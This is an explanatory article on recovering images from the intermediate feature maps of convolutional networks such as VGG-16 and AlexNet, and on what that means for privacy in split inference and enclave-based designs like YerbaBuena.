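# Reconstructing images from intermediate feature maps, and what it means for split inference

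## Split inference and what its feature maps expose

Split inference runs one neural network on two machines. A trusted machine, often a phone or a camera, computes the first layers on an image and sends the result to a server, which computes the remaining layers and returns an answer such as "tabby cat". Engineers also call this collaborative inference or split computing. The split point is the last layer the trusted machine computes. The layers up to and including the split point are the front part of the network, and the layers after it are the back part.

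The server receives feature maps ("features" for short) instead of the photograph. These are the grids of numbers that the last layer of the front part outputs. Whether this protects the photograph well enough depends on how much of the picture remains in those grids and on who is trying to get it out, though for years many engineers assumed that it did. A reconstruction attack is any method that recovers the image from its features, exactly or approximately.

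### One image through a network

Much of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition through most of the 2010s. A convenient example is VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

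A convolutional layer consists of small filters. In the first layer of VGG-16, each filter is a block of 27 weights (three pixels by three pixels by three colours). The network lays the block over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products, then moves one pixel along and repeats. The sums from all positions form a new grid, with high numbers wherever the patch matches the filter's pattern. For example, a simple filter that subtracts the brightness on the left from the brightness on the right gives 190 on pixels of brightness 10, 10, 200, which marks an edge. It gives 0 on a blank wall and −190 on 200, 10, 10. The first layer has 64 filters, so it outputs a stack of 64 grids.

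ReLU (the rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero. The −190 becomes 0, so this filter's output no longer distinguishes that edge from the blank wall, though another of the 64 filters may well have recorded it. Max pooling, which follows every two or three convolutional layers, divides each grid into two-by-two squares and keeps only the largest number in each. This discards 75% of the values and some information about exactly where a pattern was. The network ends with three fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs and the values are no longer arranged in a grid.

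Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of course notes, traces the shape of the data through the whole of VGG-16:

| Features after | Shape | Numbers | Compared with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| (the image itself) | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 1 |
| 1st group of convolutions | 224 × 224 × 64 | 3,211,264 | 21 times |
| 1st pooling | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 | 5.3 times |
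| 2nd group of convolutions | 112 × 112 × 128 | 1,605,632 | 10.7 times |
| 2nd pooling | 56 × 56 × 128 | 401,408 | 2.7 times |
| 3rd group of convolutions | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 5.3 times |
| 3rd pooling | 28 × 28 × 256 | 200,704 | 1.3 times |
| 4th group of convolutions | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 2.7 times |
| 4th pooling | 14 × 14 × 512 | 100,352 | 0.67 |
| 5th group of convolutions | 14 × 14 × 512 | 100,352 | 0.67 |
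| 5th pooling | 7 × 7 × 512 | 25,088 | 0.17 |
| 1st and 2nd fully connected | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.03 |
| 3rd fully connected (class scores) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.007 |

Until the fourth pooling layer, the features contain more numbers than the image does. In the first layer, each pixel position has three unknown colour values and 64 sums computed from them and their neighbours. Even if ReLU set half of the sums to zero, about thirty equations would remain for every three unknowns. Early features therefore give an attacker plenty of information for working out the pixels, even though they may look odd on a screen. By contrast, the thousand class scores at the end of the network are too few to determine the image's 150,528 values unless the attacker fills in the rest with an image prior, meaning knowledge of what natural images look like.

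### Why engineers split networks

The original motive for split inference was speed and battery life. In *Neurosurgeon*, named after their program for choosing the split point, Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017) timed AlexNet, an older and smaller image classifier, on a mobile development board and on a server. The server's graphics processor (GPU) took 6 milliseconds per image and the mobile GPU took 81. But uploading the 152-kilobyte image took 95 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, 180 over LTE and more than 870 over 3G. When the whole model ran on the server, the upload accounted for over 94% of the waiting time.

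A split can help because pooling shrinks the data. AlexNet's last pooling layer outputs a 6 × 6 × 256 grid, according to a Stanford lecture (Li and Johnson, 2018). The grid holds 9,216 numbers, or about 37 kilobytes at four bytes each. The next layer is the slowest in the network on the mobile GPU, taking 45% of the total running time. Splitting the network between these two layers keeps the faster layers on the device and sends little data. Over Wi-Fi, this split was twice as fast as sending the image.

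Neurosurgeon automates the choice. It first fits a formula for each type of layer that predicts the running time and the power use from the layer's dimensions. When a request comes in, it computes for every possible split point

total time = device time for the layers up to the split + size of the features ÷ upload bandwidth + server time for the layers after it

and takes the split with the smallest total. A second version of the sum minimises the energy that the device spends on computing and transmitting. Across eight applications, three kinds of wireless network and two mobile processors, the program found the fastest split in 44 of 48 cases, and answers came 3.1 times faster on average than with cloud-only processing.

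Neither sum accounts for what the server can learn from the features. For the four image networks in the test, only one of the program's 24 choices for speed was a cut inside the network. The other 23 ran everything on the device or uploaded the raw image. Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia (2021) explain in their survey *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications* that a plain split helps only where some layer outputs less data than the input, and many later networks have no such layer near the start. Even the fifth pooling layer of VGG-16 outputs about 100 kilobytes at four bytes per number, more than twice the 45 kilobytes the survey gives for an average JPEG photograph from ImageNet, the standard collection for training and testing classifiers. Designers therefore began to build artificial bottlenecks into the early layers to compress the features before they leave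 the device.

Privacy was seen as a side benefit of split computing. A JPEG file is meant to let the receiver rebuild the picture, whereas features serve only the task. Matsubara and colleagues conclude that split computing "guarantees" more privacy than sending the input, since the features may lack what a full reconstruction needs. "Guarantees" is too strong, because training an ordinary classifier does not reward it for discarding the image, and the table above gives little reason to expect that it does so before a cut in the early layers. The belief persisted, and in 2025 Ren, He and colleagues wrote in *What Your Features Reveal* that split computing is "often regarded" as privacy-preserving because the raw data stays on the device.

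The belief is right about the direction. A later layer computed only from an earlier one cannot hold more information about the image than the earlier one does. This is the data processing inequality from information theory, written I(image; later features) ≤ I(image; earlier features), where I is the mutual information, a measure of how far knowing the features narrows down what the image could be. It holds because anyone who has the earlier features and the weights can compute the later features, so the earlier features reveal everything the later ones do.

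The theorem does not give the size of the loss from one layer to the next, which can be zero. It also covers only the information in the features, so an attacker with a good image prior can produce a better picture than the features alone would allow. In networks with shortcut connections, which carry early features past several layers, the theorem applies only if one counts everything that crosses the cut.

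### Who can read the features, and with what help

The company that runs the server is the most obvious party that could read the feature maps. Security researchers usually assume that it performs its share of the computation correctly and then studies what it received. An intruder who has broken into the server sees the same data, and another customer renting part of the same physical machine may see it too if the separation between customers fails. Ordinary encryption protects the features from eavesdroppers on the network, but not from the server, which has to decrypt them to run the back part of the model.

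How well any of these readers can do depends on what they have besides the features. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), who published the first attacks on split inference in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, distinguish three levels of access:

- A white-box attacker knows the front part, its structure and its weights. Such an attacker can run any candidate image through the same layers and check whether the features match.
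- A black-box attacker does not know the weights but can submit images and see the features that come out. This yields pairs of images and features, from which the attacker can train an inversion network, a second network that takes features and outputs an image.
- A query-free attacker can do neither. This attacker may still know the network's architecture and even the images it was trained on, or may know only what sort of images those were.

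White-box access is often a realistic assumption. As He and colleagues point out, model owners commonly download a published network and deploy it unchanged, so the weights are open to everybody. In the Neurosurgeon prototype, the server stored a complete copy of the network because the split point could change between requests, so a curious operator would already have had the front part.

The attacks discussed here target the inference input, the image that a user submits for an answer. Older attacks, also called "model inversion", target the training data, the images from which the network learned its weights. He et al. expected inference inputs to be harder to recover, because training leaves traces of the training images in the weights, while a user's photograph leaves the model unchanged. This reasoning holds for an attacker who has only the model. In split inference, the server also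 has the features computed directly from the user's photograph, and Ren et al. therefore call these features the more direct point of attack.

### What an enclave promises

The trusted side can also be a trusted execution environment, or enclave, instead of a phone. An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose code and data are supposed to be hidden from the machine's owner and operating system. Intel introduced a well-known version, SGX, in 2015. With an enclave, a cloud server can run both sides of the split. The user sends an encrypted image, the enclave decrypts it and runs the front part of the network, and the same machine's ordinary processors run the rest on the resulting features.

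The promise has three parts. Isolation means that the processor blocks other programs, including the operating system and the software that manages virtual machines, from accessing the enclave's memory. Memory encryption means that the enclave's data is encrypted in main memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets nothing readable. Remote attestation lets a user check what code the enclave is running. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that traces back to a secret built into the chip. The user's software sends the image only if the fingerprint matches the expected one. Researchers have found ways around some of these protections, and even a perfect enclave protects data only while it stays inside.

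With an enclave, designers split the network because the enclave lacks the speed and memory to run all of it. Upload bandwidth is no longer a reason, since the image travels to the server either way. Because these limits force some features out of the enclave, designers ask how few layers it needs to protect.

### Scoring a reconstruction

To compare attacks, researchers need a number for how closely a reconstruction resembles the original. The oldest in common use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, which measures pixel accuracy in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255 it is

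PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Suppose an image has four pixels with the values 100, 150, 200 and 50, and the attacker recovers 110, 140, 210 and 40. Every pixel is off by 10, so the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(650.25), or about 28.1 decibels. If every pixel were off by 20, the score would drop to 22.1. Higher is better, and each halving of the error adds about six decibels.

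If three of the four pixels are perfect and the last is off by 20, the MSE is again 100 and the PSNR is again 28.1. PSNR doesn't depend on where the errors are, so a faint haze over the whole picture can lower it as much as a smear across a face. A sharp copy shifted sideways by a few pixels scores badly, although any viewer would recognise it.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two pictures window by window in brightness, contrast and structure (whether they get lighter and darker in the same places). A score of 1 means the pictures are identical, and values near 0 mean they have little likeness. A slight overall brightening has little effect on SSIM but lowers PSNR. Both metrics compare matching positions, so moved details lower the score even when the picture is still recognisable.

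LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two pictures by their feature maps rather than their pixels. It runs both through a trained recognition network and adds up the differences between their feature maps at several layers, weighted to agree with human judgements of likeness. A lower score means the pictures are more alike. Small shifts have little effect on the score, but blur makes it worse. A reconstruction with convincing hair or skin texture can score well even if that detail is invented and doesn't match the person in the photograph.

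None of these three metrics measures whether a viewer could tell what the picture shows, and methods with similar scores can differ widely in how recognisable their images are. Ren and colleagues reconstructed images from AlexNet's last convolutional layer with several methods and had a separate classifier name the object in each result. Two versions of their own attack, with and without its final step, had almost equal PSNR, at 20.6 and 20.5 decibels, yet the classifier named the right object in 28.8% of the pictures from one and 5.7% from the other. LPIPS did reflect that difference. But of two older methods, the one that scored better on both PSNR and LPIPS gave recognisable objects in 4.1% of cases, and the other in 16.1%. Counting recognised objects also misses some errors, since a reconstruction passes if it shows the right breed of dog, even when it is not the dog in the photograph.

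## The first inversions of deep networks, 2014 to 2016

An image can be recovered from an early feature map because the map can provide enough equations to solve for the pixel values. The first convolution of VGG-16 computes 3,211,264 sums, each giving a linear equation in the image's 150,528 values that anyone who knows the weights can write down. A single patch of three by three pixels has 27 unknown values and yields 64 equations, one for each filter. The patches also overlap, so most pixels belong to nine of them. If the layer only computed these sums, the image could be recovered by solving a large system of linear equations.

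ReLU removes some of the equations. Suppose three filters compute a − b, b − a and a + b from two pixels, a and b. If a is 30 and b is 10, the outputs after ReLU are 20, 0 and 40. Positive numbers pass through unchanged, so a − b = 20 and a + b = 40, which gives a = 30 and b = 10. The zero means only that b − a was not positive. Without the third filter, the attacker would have only 20 and 0, and any pair of pixels with a 20 greater than b would fit.

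Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations*, described this procedure for whole layers. The positive outputs give a set of linear equations, and if the layer is invertible, solving them gives the input directly. According to *Deep ReLU networks* (2024), a mathematical analysis of when such networks are invertible, a layer needs only as many non-zero outputs as inputs, provided the equations are independent. The first layer of VGG-16 would have enough even if half of its outputs were zero.

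The count suggests leakage but does not prove it, because the equations may not be independent. Filters that are near copies of one another give nearly the same equation. If all 64 filters ignored colour, the three million outputs would contain no information about it. The zeros also fall in different places for every image, so a layer may be invertible for one photograph and not for another. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to be invertible for every possible input. A layer with exactly twice as many has to pair each filter with its opposite, like a − b and b − a above, so that when ReLU zeroes one, it keeps the other.

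With random weights, the necessary ratio is somewhere between 3.4 and 10.5. The first layer of VGG-16 has a ratio of 21, but its weights are trained rather than random. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) reports experiments in which a ReLU layer's invertibility depended heavily on its size, its position in the network, the starting weights and the data.

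Even an invertible layer can be hard to invert in practice. Puthawala and colleagues express this through a constant C for which

‖features of x − features of y‖ ≥ C · ‖x − y‖

holds for any two inputs x and y. If C is close to zero, two quite different images can have almost identical features, and a small rounding error in the features may lead the attacker to the wrong one.

Later convolutions do not satisfy the rule of two. The second convolution of VGG-16 has only as many outputs as inputs, so some different grids must produce the same output. This is less of a problem than it seems because the layer receives only grids that the first layer computes from images. Puthawala and colleagues proved that, for specially constructed networks of any depth, just over twice as many outputs as numbers in the original input are enough to keep different inputs distinguishable.

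Max pooling passes on only the largest number in each group of four, so the attacker learns that one of the four equals this value and the others are no larger, but not which one it is. Bruna and colleagues describe this as keeping the "what" and throwing away the "where". Enough overlapping measurements of the "what" can still determine the "where". Bruna and colleagues proved that with random filters and no ReLU, max pooling stays invertible (except that an image and its negative can't be told apart) if there are at least four times as many pooled numbers as inputs. The first pooling layer of VGG-16 outputs 5.3 times as many numbers as the image contains, but the second outputs only 2.7 times as many. So even if the proof covered trained filters, it would not apply at the second pooling layer.

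A layer's output can still reveal the image even if it contains fewer numbers than the image does. These calculations allow for any grid of pixels, including pure static, but photographs are far more regular, which is why JPEG can compress them to a fraction of their raw size. The fourth pooling layer is the first whose output has fewer numbers than the image, yet that output takes up 400 kilobytes at four bytes per number, compared with 150 kilobytes for the uncompressed image at one byte per colour value. Counting gives good reason to expect leakage from the first layers, but finding where the leakage ends required trying to reconstruct the images.

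### Searching for an image with the right features

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, were the first to reconstruct images from the intermediate layers of a modern deep network. Engineers were designing networks largely by trial and error, and they wanted to understand what each layer keeps of a picture, not to attack anyone. Weinzaepfel and colleagues had already reconstructed photographs from SIFT in 2011, and Vondrick and colleagues had done so from HOG in 2013. SIFT and HOG are hand-designed descriptions of an image that record the directions of brightness changes in small areas.

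The method treats reconstruction as a search. Let Φ stand for the layers up to the chosen one, and Φ₀ for the features of the unknown image. Leaving aside a scaling constant, the program looks for the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² ÷ ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ · N(x) + λ₂ · V(x)

The first term compares the candidate image's features with the given features. The other two terms form a simple image prior, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂.

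N, the norm penalty, keeps pixel values within a normal range. It sums the sixth powers of each pixel's difference from the average image, so a pixel twice as far from the average adds 64 times as much to the penalty.

V, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

V(x) = sum over all pixels of [(right neighbour − pixel)² + (lower neighbour − pixel)²]^(β/2)

The penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels favours smooth areas over static. With the usual exponent, β = 1, a sudden jump of 10 along a row is penalised as much as ten steps of 1, and the reconstructions developed isolated spikes. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the jump and 10 for the ten small steps together. This removed the spikes but made the edges look washed out.

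The search starts from random noise, so everything in the result comes from either the features or the prior. The program runs the noise through the layers and compares the output with Φ₀. It then uses backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, to compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the sum. It changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats these steps hundreds of times. This is a white-box method because backpropagation requires the weights.

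Mahendran and Vedaldi tested their method on a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 ImageNet photographs that were not used to train the network. AlexNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. Its first filters move four pixels at a time, so its features shrink much sooner than those of VGG-16. The table gives the error for each main layer at the settings Mahendran and Vedaldi chose. The error is the distance between the features of the reconstruction and those of the original, as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two different test photographs. The layer sizes follow from the dimensions Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) list for a nearly identical network in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*.

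| AlexNet layer | Numbers | Compared with the image | Error in the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st convolution | 290,400 | 1.9 times | 10.0% |
| 1st pooling | 69,984 | 0.45 | 21.9% |
| 2nd convolution | 186,624 | 1.2 times | 12.4% |
| 2nd pooling | 43,264 | 0.28 | 18.2% |
| 3rd convolution | 64,896 | 0.42 | 14.4% |
| 4th convolution | 64,896 | 0.42 | 13.3% |
| 5th convolution | 43,264 | 0.28 | 25.7% |
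| Last pooling | 9,216 | 0.06 | 19.0% |
| 1st fully connected (FC6) | 4,096 | 0.03 | 18.6% |
| 2nd fully connected (FC7) | 4,096 | 0.03 | 17.1% |
| Class scores (FC8) | 1,000 | 0.006 | 8.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the deeper layers got a stronger smoothness prior, which made their pictures easier to interpret. With the weakest prior, the error at the fifth convolution is 12.6% instead of 25.7%.

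The pictures decline more steadily than the numbers. The first few layers are "essentially an invertible code of the image", and all five convolutional layers give photographically faithful results, though increasingly fuzzy ones. They do so even though AlexNet's features contain fewer than half as many values as the image from the first pooling layer on. (The second convolution has more, but it computes them all from that pooling layer.) A designer who judged privacy by the number of values would therefore have considered the picture safe far too early in the network. The fully connected layers give compositions of parts that resemble those in the photograph but are not the same. Inverting FC7 and FC8 for a picture of a flamingo produced several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes.

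The search could also recover part of a picture from just the corresponding five-by-five block of positions at the centre of a layer. The early layers of this network have two separate groups of channels. From one group alone, the search recovered mostly soft areas of colour, and from the other, mostly fine detail in brightness.

Two years later, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) extended the work to VGG-16. The network's first layers were also almost exactly invertible, and every layer before the fully connected ones preserved details of the particular object. A fox's nose and eyes were clearer when reconstructed from the fifth group of convolutions than from the same stage of a shallower network. This is consistent with VGG-16 having 100,352 values at that stage, compared with 43,264 in AlexNet.

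They also checked whether the search was getting stuck. For each of 24 photographs, they started it from 24 different patches of noise. Except with the strongest prior, the errors for AlexNet differed by only about two percentage points between starts. The resulting pictures therefore differed mostly because the features did not fully determine the image, not because some searches had failed.

### Matching features without recovering the picture

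The last layer, FC8, has the lowest error in the table, but its class scores don't preserve the picture best. The search has to match only 1,000 numbers and can adjust 154,587 pixel values to do it, so a huge variety of images will fit. With a weaker prior, the error at FC8 fell further, to 5.3%, but according to Mahendran and Vedaldi such reconstructions barely resembled natural images.

The error measures distance in feature space, which is how much the network's features differ between two images, rather than how much their pixels differ. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose this measure deliberately. To learn which differences between images are lost in the features, they needed images that differed from the original but had the same features. A low error therefore does not prove that an attacker has recovered the original image.

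Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, measured the Mahendran–Vedaldi method's reconstruction error in feature space and in image space, as a percentage of the average distance between two different test images. At FC8, the error was 9% in feature space and 84% in image space. At the last pooling layer, the figures were 19% and 71%.

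On the image scale, 71% is a poor result. A program that ignored the features and always returned the average of all photographs would score about the same. (The squared distance between two unrelated images is on average twice the squared distance from one image to the mean, so the ratio of the distances is about 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71.) Yet reconstructions from the last pooling layer show what was in the photograph. Their colours are off and their details have moved, which greatly increases the pixel-by-pixel error.

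### The average of all matching images

In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network to invert features, instead of searching for each image separately. They ran ImageNet's training photographs through AlexNet to collect pairs of images and features, then adjusted the inversion network until its output was as close as possible to the original pixels. The network's only image prior was what it learned from these photographs.

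Each layer of AlexNet needed its own inversion network. The one for FC8 starts with three fully connected layers, arranges their 4,096 outputs into a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels, and enlarges this grid in five steps to a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels. Each step doubles the width and height by inserting zeros between the values, and a convolution fills the gaps.

Training minimises the average squared pixel error, E‖x − f(φ)‖², where x is the image, φ its features and f the inversion network. The best possible answer to given features φ₀ is then the conditional mean:

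f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀]

This is the average of all natural images that have these features, weighted by how likely each image is. It is also called the average pre-image. A pre-image is any input that produces a given output.

Predicting the average pixel value minimizes the mean squared error. Suppose a certain pixel is black (0) in half of the images that fit the features and light grey (200) in the other half. If the network outputs 0, it is off by 200 half of the time, so its mean squared error is 20,000. If it outputs 100, it is always off by 100, so the error is 10,000. Training therefore pushes the network towards a grey that the pixel has in none of those images.

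The same thing happens across the whole picture, which is why the reconstructions are blurred. If the features determine an edge's position only to within a few pixels, the edge becomes a gradual ramp. If they encode the presence of fur but not the position of each hair, the fur becomes a flat brown patch. Details shared by all the images that match the features stay sharp. Blur therefore marks details that the features don't determine, or that the inversion network hasn't learned to recover from them.

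The average of many images that match a set of features may not match those features. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained another network to reconstruct images from FC6 using only pixel error, its images differed from the originals by 46% in image space and 79% in feature space. At the same layer, the images from Mahendran and Vedaldi's search differed by 80% in image space and 19% in feature space.

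They also give an example of how pixel error rewards blur. Pixel by pixel, a plain grey rectangle is only half as far from a pattern of black and white zebra stripes as the same stripes shifted by one stripe width. The grey rectangle's PSNR would be six decibels higher.

A blurred average also hides how varied the matching images are. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, later trained a model to sample individual images consistent with a layer's features. They used small classifiers with two convolutional layers, for handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs. Samples for the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the input. Those for the second layer agreed on objects and colours but varied in fine detail, and those for the fully connected layer varied much more.

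The model also gave a lower bound on the mutual information between image and features. By this estimate, by far the largest loss came between the first and second convolutional layers, before the candidates looked very different. Nash and colleagues suggest that human intuition about visual information may be poorly calibrated. For someone choosing a split point, this means that a picture can remain recognisable even after a large loss of information.

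### What survived to the last layer

The inversion networks of Dosovitskiy and Brox produced images very similar to the originals from AlexNet's convolutional layers, with less fine detail at each successive layer. Quality dropped visibly and pixel error roughly doubled between CONV5, their name for the output of the last pooling layer, and FC6. A year later, they reported a smaller jump for the same method, with error rising from 35% at CONV5 to 51% at FC6, 56% at FC7 and 58% at FC8. In both versions, quality fell most sharply among the deep layers at the point where the features stop being a grid. Even so, the 58% error at FC8 is a modest improvement on the 71% that the average photograph would score.

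The pictures from FC8 still had the right colours and showed large objects in roughly the right place. The Mahendran–Vedaldi reconstructions from the deepest layers lost both. Both methods used the same features, so the information must have been in them. The Mahendran–Vedaldi search probably lost it because it stops at any image that fits the features, and its prior treats all colours alike. The inversion network, by contrast, has learned from over a million photographs which colours and layouts usually go with which features.

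Dosovitskiy and Brox tested whether AlexNet's features carry colour information or the inversion network was only guessing the colours. Guessing was plausible because the network they used to invert HOG descriptors of greyscale images often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly, although the descriptors contained no colour. For the test, they changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and to blue, and the inversion network recovered the colour from AlexNet's class scores alone. A network is unlikely to guess that an apple is blue, so the scores must depend on the actual colour.

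Dosovitskiy and Brox found that most of the information about the image was in the small scores of the 995 lowest-ranked classes, which people ignore when reading the network's prediction. The reconstructed image changed little when they removed the five highest class scores, but most of it was lost when they kept only those five.

At FC6, they set every non-zero value to the same number, and the reconstructions hardly changed. So nearly everything their network could recover from FC6 came from which of the 4,096 outputs were active, a pattern that fits in 512 bytes. Coarsely rounding these features would do very little to hide the picture.

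To find out how much of the loss was due to the size of the layers, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a smaller set of numbers and rebuild it from them. They kept the same architecture but also trained AlexNet's own weights, with accurate reconstruction as the only goal. The errors at the higher layers fell sharply, and the reconstructions from CONV5 became almost perfect. CONV5's 9,216 numbers are therefore enough to hold a good likeness of a photograph. The original AlexNet loses information by that layer mainly because it was trained only to predict the right label.

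The autoencoders did best at the fourth convolutional layer and clearly worse at the first. Each autoencoder had different weights, so this is consistent with the rule that later features cannot hold more information than earlier ones. Dosovitskiy and Brox say that the first layer's four-pixel step and the pooling after it discard much of the detail. The errors were much lower without the four-pixel step. Autoencoders for deeper layers also have more layers to learn what photographs look like, and can fill in some of what is missing.

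A trained inversion network is also much faster than the search. It needs about 5 milliseconds per image on a GPU, while Dosovitskiy and Brox put the search at 6 seconds, 1,200 times as long. The gap is probably larger for deep layers. The 6 seconds match Mahendran and Vedaldi's timing for HOG, which was 60 seconds on a CPU and a tenth of that on a GPU. They later reported a few minutes on a CPU for the deep layers of a network.

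Each layer needs its own inversion network, and training one takes 15 to 60 passes through the ImageNet training set. An operator with thousands of images to reconstruct would soon save more computation than the training used. Training requires only pairs of images and their features, not access to the weights of the network being inverted. Zecheng He and colleagues later turned the search into a white-box attack on split inference and the inversion network into a black-box one.

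## Putting the first layers in an enclave: YerbaBuena, 2018

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search needs the weights of the first layers, and Dosovitskiy and Brox's inversion network needs pairs of images and features to train on. *YERBABUENA* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a cloud service that withholds both the weights and the pairs from the server. It runs the first layers of an image classifier inside an Intel SGX enclave, keeps their weights secret, and runs the remaining layers on the provider's ordinary hardware. The paper also proposes an automatic test for choosing the split point.

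### Too little memory and no accelerator

If the whole network ran inside the enclave, no features would leave it, but two limits of SGX made this impractical. On Intel's Skylake processors, all enclaves shared 128 MB of protected memory, a limit that later hardware raised. A program could exceed it by moving encrypted pages in and out of ordinary memory, but it then ran much slower. Code inside an enclave also could not access a GPU.

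The weights of VGG-16 take up 528 MB, according to *ImageNet Classification*, a page of downloadable models for the Darknet neural network software. Most of this is near the end of the network. The first fully connected layer has 25,088 × 4,096 weights, or about 411 MB at four bytes each, while the first convolution has only 1,728 weights, or 7 kilobytes. The early layers, which most need hiding, are therefore the easiest to fit in an enclave.

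Gu and colleagues tested three smaller networks, with weight files of 28, 66 and 90 MB. Even so, only the first 10 of the 28 layers of the largest network, Extraction, fitted into the enclave. Besides the weights, the enclave presumably needed room for its code, the features and working memory.

The lack of a GPU slowed inference more than the lack of memory. Darknet lists 4.8 milliseconds per image for the Extraction model on a GPU and 0.97 seconds on a single processor core, about 200 times as long. Users who could wait could still run the whole model inside the enclave. *Occlumency* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2019) ran inference under SGX with at most 72% more delay than in an unprotected environment. A GPU makes a far larger difference than that, but only the layers outside the enclave can use one.

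### Three ways features leak

Gu and colleagues illustrate the risk with a photograph taken from the driver's seat of a Tesla. The dashboard shows a speed of 53 miles per hour. The touchscreen map shows the car heading east in the Yerba Buena Tunnel, part of the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland. The screen also shows the driver's music albums and car settings. From this photograph, a classifier outputs only five guesses: racer, beach wagon, limousine, sports car and cab.

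The features a model computes between the input photograph and its final guesses can leak information in three ways. The simplest is visible likeness, which Gu and colleagues call explicit disclosure. Anyone can display a feature map as a greyscale picture, and some pictures from the early layers still show the scene, so an attacker only has to look at them.

The pictures from deeper layers no longer make sense to a viewer, but they may still contain information that a reconstruction attack can recover. Gu and colleagues cite both the search and the inversion network as examples of such attacks.

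The third leak comes from interpreting individual neurons, the units that compute the numbers in a feature map. Researchers can trace a neuron's activity back to the parts of the image that caused it. An attacker who learns that certain neurons respond to steering wheels can use their activity to detect steering wheels in later images, without reconstructing those images. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacker needs the model's weights to do this.

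From these leaks and two more obvious ones, at the entrance and the exit of the network, they derive four principles. Without proper protection, a public cloud should not reveal:

1. the original images;
2. features that look like the original images;
3. the weights that produce the features, or the ability to query them;
4. the names of the classes.

The fourth principle concerns the network's output. A high score for "sports car" reveals something about the photograph, even to a server that has no access to the image.

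### From encrypted photograph to answer

The customer in this design owns a trained network and wants to run it in somebody else's cloud. Before uploading anything, the customer splits the network on a local machine and encrypts the front part with a secret key. The back part goes to the provider in plaintext. An image then takes the following route:

1. The customer encrypts the image with the same key and sends it to the cloud.
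2. The enclave, which has received the key over a secure connection, decrypts the front part and the image.
3. The enclave runs the front part and copies the resulting features into ordinary memory.
4. The provider's hardware runs the back part on these features and produces a list of class scores.
5. The enclave matches the scores to the class names, so that the server sees only numbered classes.

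The design is described as "ternary model partitioning" because it divides the model into three pieces. The front part and the class names are inside the enclave, and the back part is outside.

Encrypting the front part of the network hides its weights, but encryption alone would not stop the server from submitting its own photographs to the enclave and acting as a black-box attacker. YerbaBuena therefore uses authenticated encryption. Each message carries a tag that only someone with the customer's key can compute, and the enclave refuses images whose tag is wrong.

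In an earlier version of the paper, where the system is called DeepEnclave, Gu and colleagues report that their prototype left out the design's remote attestation because Intel's licensing procedure was unclear. A customer of that prototype would have had no proof of which code was receiving the key.

### A classifier as the judge of likeness

The second principle requires a way to tell when features no longer look like the image. The three test networks produce 5,040, 12,880 and 107,888 feature maps for a single photograph, too many for people to inspect, so Gu and colleagues used a classifier. They turned each feature map into a picture, fed that picture to a second copy of the same network, and compared the resulting class probabilities with those for the original photograph. They reasoned that the network should classify the two pictures alike if they look alike.

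The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = sum over all classes k of pₖ · log(pₖ ÷ qₖ)

Here p is the set of probabilities for the photograph, and q is the set for the feature map's picture. Suppose there are three classes, and the photograph's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A picture with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.03, so the network classifies the two almost identically. A picture with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 has a divergence of 1.17.

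Gu and colleagues decide whether the divergence is large enough by comparing it with that of a uniform guess, which gives every class the same probability and represents an attacker who knows nothing about the photograph. In the example, the uniform guess has a divergence of 0.30. The first feature map fails the test because its divergence is below 0.30, and the second passes.

The test judges each layer by its most revealing feature map, dividing the lowest divergence in the layer by the divergence of the uniform guess. A ratio above 1 means that even this feature map is a worse guide than the uniform guess. The customer cuts the network at a point from which the ratio stays above 1, or accepts a lower threshold to get a smaller front part.

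### Where the cuts fell

The smallest of the three networks, the Darknet Reference Model, has 17 layers. In the earlier version of the paper, the divergences for its first layer range from 1.2 to 5.9, and the uniform guess scores 3.88. At least one feature map is far closer to the photograph than a uniform guess, so the layer fails the test. From the third layer on, the lowest divergences approach the uniform guess's score and then exceed it, so Gu and colleagues cut the network there. The final version moves the cut to the fourth layer.

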